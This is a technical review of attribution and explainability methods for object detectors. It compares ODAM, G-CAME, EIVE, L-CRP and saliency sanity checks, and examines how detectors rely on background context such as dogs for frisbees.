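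Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, use the same product as DetGrad-CAM but call it FullGrad-CAM. Their FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to 0 before multiplying. They applied both to YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN detectors they had trained on driving images from BDD-100K. To compare the maps with where people look, they added up the maps of all the objects in an image. Adding them partly loses the link between a map and a single box, since a bright patch of road between two cars could belong to either one. The separate maps are therefore better suited to looking for shortcuts.

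Keeping the gradient at each position can also make a map perform worse. On MS-COCO images, Liu and colleagues started from a black canvas, uncovered the pixels in order of importance and recorded how much of the detector's confidence returned. For one randomly chosen object per image, FullGrad-CAM scored 0.005 and plain Grad-CAM scored 0.129, where higher is better. This is surprising because Grad-CAM assigns so much importance to other objects. The likely reason is that the raw gradients are sparse. In YOLOv5s, they covered only small areas, so the test may have begun by uncovering a few specks that no detector could recognise. A smoothed version of the same formula scored 0.160, which fits this explanation, although that version also weighted positive and negative values differently.

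### ODAM and the separate maps for class and position

ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps), the method of Zhao and Chan, has smoothing built in. It blurs the gradients of each channel before multiplying them by the activations:

H = max(0, Σₖ Φ(∂y/∂Aᵏ) × Aᵏ)

Here Φ is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each gradient with an average of itself and its neighbours, weighted towards the nearest. The width of the blur depends on the size of the predicted object. ODAM is the same as DetGrad-CAM with no blur, and the same as Grad-CAM when the blur is so wide that every position gets the same average. Between these extremes, ODAM can bring back a little of the original problem. For example, if the blur gives the left boat a tenth of the right boat's gradient, the left boat's importance becomes 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 instead of 0.

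In practice, this leakage seems small enough for people to see which object a map belongs to. Zhao and Chan showed users maps for images from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd photographs, and asked them to draw a box around the person the detector had found. The users chose correctly for 14 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps, 61 per cent of the D-RISE maps and 94 per cent of the ODAM maps. ODAM also took only about 2 milliseconds per map with an FCOS detector, while D-RISE needed about 3 minutes per image with 5,000 masks.

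Users could succeed at this task even with an unfaithful map, as long as it showed the person's silhouette. The result still shows that ODAM's maps are instance-specific, which a shortcut test in a crowd requires.

The y in the formula can be any number the detector outputs, as long as it has a derivative. This lets ODAM make one map for the class score and one for each edge of the box, whereas D-RISE combines class and position in a single similarity score. In the examples Zhao and Chan examined, the class score depended mostly on the middle of the object and the edges depended on its extremities. So if a pedestrian's box ends at the knees, the map for the bottom edge is the one to check.

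They used the separate maps to investigate several errors. In one photograph, a surfboard's box extended too far to the right, and the map for the right edge highlighted a person's leg. For another misplaced surfboard box, the map highlighted the horizon. In a more typical context error, the detector found a person repairing a wheel but also reported a motorcycle in the same place, and the map for "motorcycle" highlighted parts of two motorcycles parked nearby.

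The motorcycle map suggests that the parked motorcycles caused the error. This is a good hypothesis, but Zhao and Chan did not test it by removing them. The wheel in the person's hands could have caused the error, alone or together with the parked motorcycles. Because each map takes only milliseconds to compute, an engineer could screen thousands of detections for such patterns and then edit only the most suspicious images.

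### Methods that assume the answer

G-CAME (2023) multiplies the map by a Gaussian weight that is highest at the object's centre and falls towards 0 with distance. This leaves little clutter in the background and gives the maps an advantage on benchmarks that reward importance inside the box.

Multiplying by a Gaussian can hide a shortcut. Suppose a different detector recognises the right-hand boat mostly by the water. Its gradients are 2.0 for the water and 0.16 for the boat, so with the same activations as before the products are 4.0 and 0.8. The detector depends on the water five times as much as on the boat, and DetGrad-CAM shows this. A Gaussian centred on the boat, with a standard deviation of half a grid cell, leaves the boat's value at 0.8. The water is one cell away, where the weight is e⁻² or about 0.14, so its value falls to 0.54 and the brightest point is now on the boat. If the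 water were two cells away, its value would fall to 0.001 and it would disappear from the map.

A G-CAME map therefore can't show that the detector relies on something far from the box, and a dark background in the map isn't evidence that the detector ignores the background. The map may still help show which part of an object matters, for example whether a detector recognises a lorry by its wheels or its cab. Hiding the background does no harm if an engineer has already decided that it is irrelevant, but in a safety case the map would have to support that decision.

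ODAM's Gaussian blurs the gradients in the same way across the whole grid, regardless of where the box is, so it can smear a distant cue but not suppress it. But near the edge of the box, the blur can make it hard to separate a pedestrian's shoes from the pavement.

HAG-XAI (Human Attention-Guided XAI), the method that uses Liu and colleagues' smoothed formula, builds in an expectation about the answer less directly, by adjusting its settings until the maps resemble human gaze. Forty-nine people searched 160 driving scenes for vehicles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The method then tuned eight numbers, which set the widths and strengths of two blurs and the weights of positive and negative values. Because the same eight numbers apply to every image, they can't erase one particular kerb, so the distortion should be much milder than with G-CAME. But the tuning still favours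 maps that look the way a person would expect. If the detector finds cars by their shadows and people look at the windscreens, the settings that best match human gaze may not be the most faithful to the detector.

Another option is to change the detector itself so that its maps become cleaner. Zhao and Chan's Odam-Train does this by adding two penalties during training, one for differences between the maps of proposals for the same object and one for similarity between the maps of different objects. If two pedestrians stand on the same kerb and the detector uses the kerb to find both, their maps overlap there, so the second penalty pushes the detector to change.

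A detector might respond to Odam-Train by relying less on the kerb, which would be a real improvement, or by using the kerb in a way that contributes less to the maps. The maps alone can't distinguish these outcomes, because the training optimised them directly. Accuracy on ordinary crowd scenes can't distinguish them either, because the test images contain the same kerbs as the training images. With Odam-Train, average precision on CrowdHuman went from 87.8 to 87.5 for one detector and from 86.9 to 87.0 for another. Zhao and Chan note an apparent trade-off between faithfulness and telling objects apart, "since high object discrimination implies not using context information". If a detector does use context, a map that perfectly separates neighbouring objects may therefore omit some of that context.

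### EIVE and the attention of detection transformers

*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) uses attention weights instead of gradients. It works on detection transformers, which start with a fixed set of object queries, each a list of numbers that may develop into one detection. In each of several decoder layers, every query collects information from the image, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each position. EIVE finds the query that best matches the object in class and position, and turns its attention weights in each layer into a map. This took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on MS-COCO, about a third or a quarter of the time ODAM took on the same detectors.

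EIVE then combines the maps of six layers by taking the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of their values. The final value is the square root of the product of these two means. Because the geometric mean multiplies the values together, one value near 0 pulls the result down.

Suppose two equally weighted layers both give the object 0.5, while the road gets 0.4 in the first and 0.001 in the second. The object stays at 0.5. The road has an arithmetic mean of 0.2 and a geometric mean of 0.02, so its final value is √(0.2 × 0.02), or about 0.06. This gives the road about an eighth of the object's importance, compared with two-fifths in a plain average.

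Xiang and colleagues intend this, to suppress "scattered contextual activations", because they expect a query to return to the relevant regions in layer after layer. But a query keeps at least some of the information it has collected. If it attends to the road in the first layer, it can use that information later without attending to the road again. Strong attention to the road in a single layer could therefore determine the detection, and the combined map would suppress it as noise.

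On Cityscapes street images, the share of a Deformable DETR detector's map inside the labelled box was 62 per cent with a plain average of the layers and 86 per cent with EIVE's combination. The detector relied on its surroundings equally in both cases, because only the method of combining the layers had changed, but a manufacturer could report either number. This is a less extreme version of G-CAME's problem, since EIVE doesn't use distance from the box when it combines the layers and would keep a distant cue that stood out in all of them.

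Xiang and colleagues investigated classification errors using only the last layer, without the combination, so that the map would reflect the final prediction. In several of these errors, the detector had labelled a person as a bed, and the attention had spread to the quilt, the pillow or a wooden board. Their own examples suggest that the unprocessed map is better for studying context.

Even an unprocessed attention map shows only where a query collected information. Zhao and Chan point out that the detector may not use everything it attends to. They give an example from DETR, an earlier detection transformer. Some attention maps from its encoder, the part of the network before the decoder, covered the surroundings of a remote control, but ODAM's class map showed less reliance on those surroundings. The encoder also mixes information between positions before any query reads it, so a query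 that attends only to a car may still receive information about the road.

Xiang and colleagues also offer an optional training step that penalises attention far from the labelled box. For a Deformable DETR on MS-COCO, it raised the share of the map inside the box from 79 to 94 per cent and the detector's average precision from 38.2 to 39.6. Unlike combining layers, this step changes what the decoder does, so the map may be cleaner partly because the detector relies less on context. But the penalty applies only to the decoder, so the detector could still learn to bring in information about the road through the encoder. Testing detectors trained with and without the penalty on cars without roads, as in the Cityscapes cut-out experiment, would be more convincing than comparing their maps.

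### Which layer, and how fine a grid

The choice of layer can hide the detector's use of context even when the formula does not. In many YOLO detectors, the last layer calculates each box's scores from the activations at a single grid position, so the gradient in the layer just before it is 0 everywhere else. For every detection, DetGrad-CAM would produce one spot at that position, normally inside the box. The spot would look the same whether the detector recognised the pedestrian or the pavement, because earlier layers have already gathered information from the surroundings into that position.

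Two-stage detectors raise a similar problem. After Faster R-CNN generates its proposals, it cuts out the part of the activation grid under each one and reduces it to 7 by 7 cells, a step known as RoI pooling. A map computed from this point on cannot show anything outside the proposal, so Liu and colleagues used the last convolutional layer before this step. Their maps still had a grid-like pattern, which they attribute to the pooling. A regular row of bright spots along a road may therefore not correspond to anything in the scene.

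At earlier layers, each activation depends on a smaller patch of the image, so its position is a better guide to where the information came from, but the maps are rougher. When Zhao and Chan compared layers, the later ones gave smoother and more concentrated maps. Some of that concentration arises because the network has already moved information towards the object, so a map that tightens around a pedestrian from one layer to the next doesn't show that the pavement has stopped affecting the detection.

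The share of an ODAM map that falls inside the labelled box varies widely between published studies on MS-COCO. Zhao and Chan found 73 per cent for an FCOS detector, using a late layer that combines several resolutions. Xiang and colleagues found 26 per cent for DETR, using the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that first processes the image. The studies also used different detectors and selected objects differently, so the layer is only one possible reason for the gap. But a safety case that quotes such a share without naming the layer would be hard to interpret.

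Gradient maps also have limited resolution. The last layer of a typical backbone has one position for every 32 by 32 pixels. On a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is a grid of about 60 by 34, much finer than D-RISE's default but still too coarse to separate a pedestrian 20 pixels wide from the pavement. Many systems shrink the image first, which makes the grid coarser still. The software then enlarges the grid by blending neighbouring values, which produces a smooth blob that does not follow the pedestrian's outline. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their activations represent simpler patterns, such as edges and textures, and it is harder to interpret the importance of one such pattern to a detection.

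### The same map on three scales

Before displaying a map, most software rescales it so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining YOLO*, found that this step can change the conclusions people draw. They applied Grad-CAM to the small detector Tiny YOLO v3 on Cityscapes street scenes, and made separate maps for the class probability and the objectness score. They rescaled the maps in three ways: each detection separately, all detections in an image together, or all detections in the whole set of images together.

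In one scene, the detector wrongly reported a truck on a red poster, apparently because of a white rectangular block of text. When they rescaled the map by itself, it was bright for both scores, which suggested a confident mistake. When they rescaled it together with the rest of the set, it was very faint, and they concluded that the detector's confidence had been low. Rescaling the map separately had hidden how small its values were, as can also happen with D-RISE's maps of missed objects.

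The common scale may not always be better. Suppose one pedestrian's map peaks at 8 on the person and has a value of 2 on the kerb, while the map for a second, barely detected pedestrian peaks at 0.4 on the person and has a value of 0.3 on the kerb. All other values are close to 0.

| Pedestrian | Kerb, rescaled per detection | Kerb, common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly detected | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Barely detected | 0.75 | 0.04 |

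On the common scale, the kerb seems to matter much more for the first pedestrian, but relative to the person, it matters three times as much for the second. An engineer who used only the common scale would overlook the kerb in the detections closest to failing. Reporting the unscaled peak next to each separately rescaled map would avoid both mistakes.

When maps are shown on a common scale, their brightness also depends on whether the experimenter differentiates the raw score or the probability. Many detectors convert the raw score into a probability s with a curve that flattens out near 0 and 1 and has slope s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. If the experimenter differentiates the probability, a detection at 0.99 can therefore have a map about 25 times fainter than one at 0.5 with the same activations and raw-score gradients.

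Kirchknopf and colleagues' maps also show the problem of the three boats. For a correctly detected person, the class map lit up most of the people in the scene, and the objectness map lit up everything the detector treated as a possible object. They present these maps as explanations of individual detections, but rescaling cannot make the maps specific to one detection, because it changes the brightness of the other people without removing them.

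## The frisbee and the dog: measuring how much a detector uses the background

An attribution map can show where the evidence for a detection lies, but not what the detector recognised there. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) argues that the bright region usually resembles the predicted box, so ordinary maps add little for detectors. If the map for a pedestrian is bright all over the pedestrian, an engineer learns little that the box did not already show.

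Dreyer and colleagues' method, L-CRP (Concept Relevance Propagation for Localization Models), splits the map for one detection into one map for each channel of a chosen layer. If a channel responds to dogs, its map can show that the detector used a dog as evidence for a frisbee. They then tested some of these findings by removing the dog from the image or switching off the channels that respond to it.

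### Passing the class score back to the pixels

L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the class score of a detection and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. Researchers call these shares relevance. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, the amount it passes back to neuron i is

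Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, normally the activation of neuron i times the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j. The relevance of neuron i is the total relevance it receives from the neurons it feeds into.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and two input neurons, one that responds to the disc of a frisbee and one that responds to dog fur. The disc neuron has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. The fur neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.6. The contributions total 1.8, so the disc neuron receives 1.2/1.8 of the 0.9 relevance, or 0.6, and the fur neuron receives the remaining 0.3.

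The formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the fur neuron contributed −1.1 instead, the sum would be only 0.1, and the formula would assign 10.8 to the disc neuron and −9.9 to the fur neuron. These still add up to 0.9, but the individual values are mostly noise. One variant, LRP-ε, shrinks them by adding a small number to the denominator. Another, LRP-z⁺, ignores negative contributions, so the disc neuron would receive the full 0.9 and the fur neuron nothing.

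LRP-z⁺ gives the smoothest maps, and Dreyer and colleagues use it to measure how much a detector relies on the background. But like the gradient methods that discard negative values, it can't show evidence against a detection.

To explain one detection, L-CRP starts from the box's class score and sets all the other outputs to 0. It therefore explains why the detector chose the class, but not why the box's edges are where they are. The calculation takes seconds.

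### One map for each channel

To make a map for a dog channel, L-CRP runs the backward pass to that channel's layer, sets the relevance of every other channel there to 0, and continues to the pixels. In the example above, only the fur neuron's 0.3 would continue, and the map would show which pixels it came from.

An ordinary LRP map is the sum of all these channel maps, so a weak cue can disappear in it. Suppose 90 per cent of the relevance falls on a frisbee that covers 1,000 pixels and 10 per cent falls on a dog that covers 20,000. Each dog pixel is then 180 times fainter than a frisbee pixel, and the dog looks black. The dog channel's own map would show the dog clearly.

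The map does not show what the channel responds to. To find out, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images in which the channel had the most relevance, crop them to the relevant part, and have a person decide what the crops have in common. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) developed this procedure for classifiers in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They named two channels in one bird classifier "red spot" and "black eyes", and acknowledge that the names rest on their "subjective understanding" of the example images.

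It is easier to test whether relevance identifies the channels that matter. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the channels of a layer one by one, starting with the most relevant, and measured how quickly the raw class score fell. They repeated this for 100 detections in many layers. For YOLOv6, the speed of the fall, where higher means faster, was rated 1.45 with LRP-ε, 1.20 with LRP-z⁺ and 1.00 when they ranked the channels by average activation. Both relevance rankings therefore did better than activation, but the advantage of LRP-z⁺, the smoother rule, was less than half that of LRP-ε.

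*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a YOLOv6 detector that finds cars in drone photographs of floods. LRP-ε again did well, and ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than a random order. A channel can be very active because of something in the image that is irrelevant to the detection.

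### The context score and the background sensitivity

L-CRP's context score is the share of a channel's positive attribution that falls outside the labelled box, averaged over n detections:

Cᵢ = (1/n) Σ (positive attribution outside the box / all positive attribution)

If a dog channel has a relevance of 0.30 for a frisbee detection and 0.27 of that falls outside the frisbee's box, the score for that detection is 0.9. Dreyer and colleagues average this score over the 15 detections of a class in which the channel was most relevant, so the average reflects cases where the channel has the most influence, which may not be typical.

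The score has to be calculated separately for each class, because the same channel can respond to part of the object in one class and to the background in another. Dreyer and colleagues found a YOLOv6 channel that responds to a wavy texture, which occurs in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats.

The context score also has the problem that boxes contain some background. If a dog has the frisbee in its mouth, part of its snout is inside the frisbee's box, and the score counts the snout as frisbee. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a channel ignores the background.

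Background sensitivity measures how much the channel's relevance changes when the experimenter alters everything outside the object:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σ |Rᵢ − R′ᵢ| / max(|Rᵢ|, |R′ᵢ|)

Here Rᵢ is the channel's relevance in the original image and R′ᵢ its relevance in the altered one. If the dog channel's relevance drops from 0.30 to 0.06, the sensitivity is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Dreyer and colleagues altered the background with grey noise, coloured noise, plain grey or a random colour, each at full strength and mixed half and half with the original. They tested these eight alterations on 60 detections.

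If the context score works, channels with a high score should also have high sensitivity. Dreyer and colleagues checked this on four networks, for the 50 most relevant channels of each class. Only the two YOLO networks are detectors. The other two, UNet, which they trained on Cityscapes street scenes, and DeepLabV3+, are segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For comparison, they also calculated the context score from relevance within the layer itself, without tracing it back to the pixels, and from raw activations.

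| Context score based on | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP maps | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Raw activations | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The four middle columns give the correlation between the context score and the sensitivity. The error is the typical difference between the two (the root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1.

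A correlation of 0.71 means the context score accounts for about half the variation in sensitivity between channels. For the street scenes, where the correlation is 0.55, it accounts for only 30 per cent. Raw activations do almost as well on this measure, so an engineer who only wants to rank channels by their use of the background would gain little from L-CRP.

The advantage is much larger when measured by error. In one photograph, a channel for the spotted skin of giraffes was active on every giraffe, so the activations on the other giraffes counted as background for the one being explained, which made the context score too high. If the score is too high by a similar amount for most channels, the error increases but the correlation barely changes.

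However, the context score and the sensitivity can differ even when both are right, so some of the "error" only reflects their different definitions. For example, a channel may respond only when a disc and a dog appear together. Half of its relevance may fall on the dog, which gives a context score of 0.5, but blanking out the dog switches the channel off completely, which gives a sensitivity of 1. The half-strength alterations have the opposite effect, because they leave the dog partly visible and so reduce the sensitivity of a channel that responds only to dogs.

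A more serious problem is that both numbers in the check depend on relevance. The sensitivity measures how much the channel's relevance changes, not how much the detection changes. If LRP assigns a channel too much relevance, both numbers are wrong but may still agree.

The sensitivity can also be high for a channel that responds only to the object. Relevance starts from the class score, so a noisy background that halves the score will tend to halve the relevance of every channel. A channel for the frisbee's disc, with a context score near 0, could then have a sensitivity of 0.5. One could avoid relying on relevance by switching the channel off and measuring how much the class score falls, first with the original background and then with the altered one.

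In the 2023 workshop version of the paper, Dreyer and colleagues changed the sensitivity to give more weight to detections in which the channel had more relevance. They reported one correlation per method, 0.69 for L-CRP and 0.65 for raw activations. Depending on the network, the error was 0.16 to 0.20 for L-CRP and 0.36 to 0.48 for raw activations. They also added Grad-CAM, with a correlation of 0.25, and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, with 0.40. L-CRP's lead over these two is large, but the check probably favours it, because the relevance used in the sensitivity also comes from LRP.

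### Removing the dog

Dreyer and colleagues noticed that several channels relevant to YOLOv6's frisbee detections responded to features of dogs. When they painted the dog out of a photograph of a dog and a frisbee, filling the gap with plausible background, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee.

They also set the activations of three dog channels to 0, leaving the photographs intact. The raw class score for "frisbee" fell by about 6 per cent on average when a dog was present, but did not change significantly when there was no dog.

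These interventions are stronger evidence than a map of the dog channels. The map estimates how the network arrived at its score, but it could be unfaithful, or the dog could be a redundant cue that the detector doesn't need. Painting out the dog directly tests whether the detector still finds the frisbee. The map is still useful for suggesting what to try, since there are about 22 million ways to choose three of the layer's 512 channels.

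Neither experiment is conclusive by itself. The missed frisbee comes from a single photograph, and painting out a dog may also disturb the pixels around a nearby frisbee. Painting out a dog-sized patch of grass equally close to the frisbee would show whether the editing alone can cause a miss. Dreyer and colleagues do not report this test.

Switching off the channels doesn't change the image, but it puts the network into a state that may never occur naturally. The photographs without dogs are only a partial control. They suggest that the channels carry little information about the frisbee itself, but a dog channel is presumably almost inactive when there is no dog, so setting it to 0 changes very little. A better control would switch off three channels that are just as active but respond to something irrelevant, such as a tree behind the dog.

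The size of the effect is also puzzling. If the raw score for a frisbee is 2, the confidence is 0.88, and lowering the raw score by 6 per cent reduces the confidence to 0.87, which would not normally make a detector miss an object. Perhaps the frisbee in the edited photograph was already close to the threshold, or other channels and layers carried most of the information about the dog, and painting out the dog removes all of it.

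Alternatively, the dog may mainly help the detector form a box, an effect that the class score of an existing box doesn't capture. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) found such a pattern when they pasted objects onto photographs of other places. On the backgrounds where an object was least likely to occur, the share of objects with at least one well-placed proposal, whatever its confidence, fell by 22.5 per cent. Where a proposal still formed, its confidence fell by only 3.3 per cent on average.

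If YOLOv6 behaves the same way, the 6 per cent greatly understates its reliance on dogs. L-CRP can't detect this kind of reliance because it needs a box to start from. Counting the frisbees the detector misses with the dog channels switched off would be more informative than averaging the class score.

### Surfboards and persons

Dreyer and colleagues also compared the surfboard and person classes. In the training images, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of persons appeared with a surfboard. Switching off channels for persons lowered the surfboard score more than switching off channels for surfboards lowered the person score. In four photographs, switching off three channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard.

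They had expected this difference. Training almost never penalises a detector for using persons as evidence for surfboards, because surfboards nearly always appear with a person. But persons appear in so many settings that a detector has to learn to recognise them without a surfboard. By the same reasoning, anyone testing a pedestrian detector should start with whatever appears with nearly all the pedestrians in its training images, such as pavement, and worry less about things that appear with them only occasionally, such as dogs.

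A single pair of classes can't establish this explanation, though. A person standing on a surfboard overlaps with it, so the channels for persons may carry some information about the board. The three channels on each side may also have carried different amounts of the relevant information.

### Channels are not the same as concepts

Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a separate concept, but one channel can respond to several things. Switching off the wavy-texture channel to remove the water around a boat would also affect blankets and feathers. Information about dogs may also be spread over dozens of channels, in which case switching off three of them would leave most of it in place.

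In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) use weighted combinations of channels instead. They collect images with and without a concept, such as "wheel", and train a linear classifier on the detector's activations to distinguish the two sets. The classifier's weights define a direction, and LRP then passes back only the relevance along that direction. They applied this method to the detectors SSD and Faster R-CNN. An engineer no longer has to guess what a channel means, but has to know in advance which concept to test, so the method is less suited to finding an unexpected shortcut.

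The learned direction can also contain a shortcut. Wild animals mostly appear in front of vegetation, so a direction for "animal" may partly represent leaves and grass. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested this by placing objects on new backgrounds, for more than 50 concepts and seven types of network. The directions frequently depended on the background, and some worked worse on road scenes. A direction that depends on the background would be poorly suited to testing whether a detector confuses animals with their surroundings.

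Even imprecise channels can reveal errors that an ordinary map would not show. Heydari and colleagues grouped the detector's training detections by how much relevance each channel had, which gave four typical profiles, corresponding to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and various blurry cars. In one new photograph, the detector labeled a window in a roof as a white car. A channel for the side windows of white vehicles had far more relevance than in the nearest typical profile, so the method flagged the detection as unusual.

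An ordinary attribution map that highlighted the roof window would have looked reasonable, because the window was inside the predicted box. But this is one example from a detector trained on only 435 flood images, and Heydari and colleagues do not report how often the method flags correct detections. The profiles also add up each channel's relevance over the whole image, so a channel for car windows counts the same whether it responds to the detected car or to one parked beside it.

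### The same dependence in newer detectors

The frisbee experiments used a YOLOv6 from 2022. Detectors have improved since then, but they still lose accuracy when objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and the transformers RF-DETR and D-FINE, on images with a single object pasted onto a new background. The number of missed objects rose least for Deformable DETR (90 per cent) and most for Faster R-CNN (227 per cent). For YOLO26 it rose by 159 per cent.

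These are relative increases, so a detector that missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after an increase of 227 per cent. Some of the increase may come from the pasting, because the share of objects with a well-placed proposal fell by 9.9 per cent even on the backgrounds where they were most likely to occur. Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar pattern in unedited photographs, where average precision was 23 to 35 per cent lower in the least likely settings than in intermediate ones. Pasting therefore can't be the whole explanation, though objects in unusual places may also be harder to see.

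Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, studied the effect of nearby objects rather than the background. They calculated which pairs of classes occur together more often than chance in MS-COCO, which gave them typical pairs such as dog and frisbee. They then compared detection of the same class in photographs with typical and atypical partners. With atypical partners, the average precision of Co-DINO, a transformer detector, was 9.5 points lower for a small version of the network and 5.4 points lower for a larger one.

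They also tried to remove this dependence by pasting objects next to unusual partners during training. For the small version, the gap fell from 6.3 points with standard training to 1.0 in computer-generated test scenes, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 in real photographs. The generated scenes contain a few fully visible objects, so much of the gap in real photographs may have other causes, such as clutter or partly hidden objects.

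Both studies measure how much accuracy detectors lose without their usual context, but they don't identify which cue was missing when a detector failed on a particular image. L-CRP could suggest candidate cues, and the edited images could be used to test them. If the channels with high context scores were the ones that lost most of their activation in the images where the detector failed, that would support the context score with evidence that doesn't itself depend on relevance.

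## Randomising the detector: do the maps change?

A detector's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned, including any shortcut. If an engineer replaces them with random numbers, the detector can no longer tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and a map that explained its detections should look very different. If the map stays the same, it did not show what the detector had learned.

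This check needs no edited photographs or planted marks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, along with a second test that randomises the training labels. They found that some widely used attribution methods failed.

### Random weights and random labels

In the weight test, the experimenter makes a map for a trained network, randomises the weights of the last layer, and makes the map again. The experimenter then randomises the earlier layers one by one, from last to first, making a new map each time, until the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers and left the rest intact, to see which layers the map depends on.

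In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may be labelled "shirt", and trains a second network of the same design until its answers match the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares its maps with the original network's maps for the same test images. If a map for a medical scan looks the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

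An edge detector shows why a map that stays the same after randomisation is disqualified as an explanation. The program marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no neural network, but on a street photograph it traces the pedestrian's silhouette, which is what many people expect a good explanation to highlight. The same silhouette would appear whether the object detector relied on the pedestrian or on the pavement, so it is not evidence for either.

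Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients as usual but sets negative ones to 0 at each ReLU on the way back through the network. A ReLU is a component that replaces negative numbers with 0. Guided backpropagation's maps for an ImageNet classifier barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

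The verdict on integrated gradients depends on whether the experimenter looks at the signs. This method averages the gradients over a series of images that fade in from black, then multiplies the average by the pixel's brightness. For a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the map is simply brightness times weight. Suppose four pixels show a light jacket on a dark road:

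| Pixel | Brightness | Trained weight | Random weight | Trained map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Jacket, left | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| Jacket, right | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| Kerb | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Both maps rank the pixels in the same order if the signs are ignored, so their rank correlation is 1, but it is −0.8 with the signs included. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real photographs. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. An engineer who views integrated gradients in a single colour could therefore mistake the shape of the input for an explanation.

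### Fifteen photographs and six criteria

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended both tests to detectors. They used Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0, all trained on MS-COCO. For each detector, they made maps with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad versions of both, which average the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added. They made separate maps for the class and for the edges of the box.

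For the weight test, they randomised a quarter, half, three-quarters and finally all of the weights, starting from the last layers. They inspected the maps for 15 randomly chosen images and scored each combination of detector and method on six criteria.

| Question about the randomised detector's map | Answer that earns a point |
|---|---|
| Does it look like the output of an edge detector? | No |
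| Does it highlight only the object being explained? | No |
| Does it highlight more than one object? | Yes |
| Has the texture changed? | Yes |
| Does it show artefacts, such as a checkerboard? | No |
| Has the range of values changed? | Yes |

The opposite answer subtracts a point, so each unfavourable answer leaves the score 2 lower than a favourable one would. A combination that gains a point on any criterion also gets one extra point, which makes the maximum 7.

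| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

SSD lost points because its maps still traced edges when the weights were random, although they traced the edges of other things as well as those of the person whose detection was being explained. With Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern across the image. For the two guided methods, the maps also changed too little in texture and did not spread to several objects.

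Padmanabhan and colleagues also measured the change with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The guided maps for Faster R-CNN kept a relatively high SSIM because of the checkerboard, even though its centre moved. SSIM can therefore be high when two maps share a checkerboard but highlight different places.

From these scores, Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that how well a detection can be explained depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The Faster R-CNN results don't fit this well, because replacing guided backpropagation with integrated gradients raised that detector's score by 4 points, twice the gap between SSD and EfficientDet.

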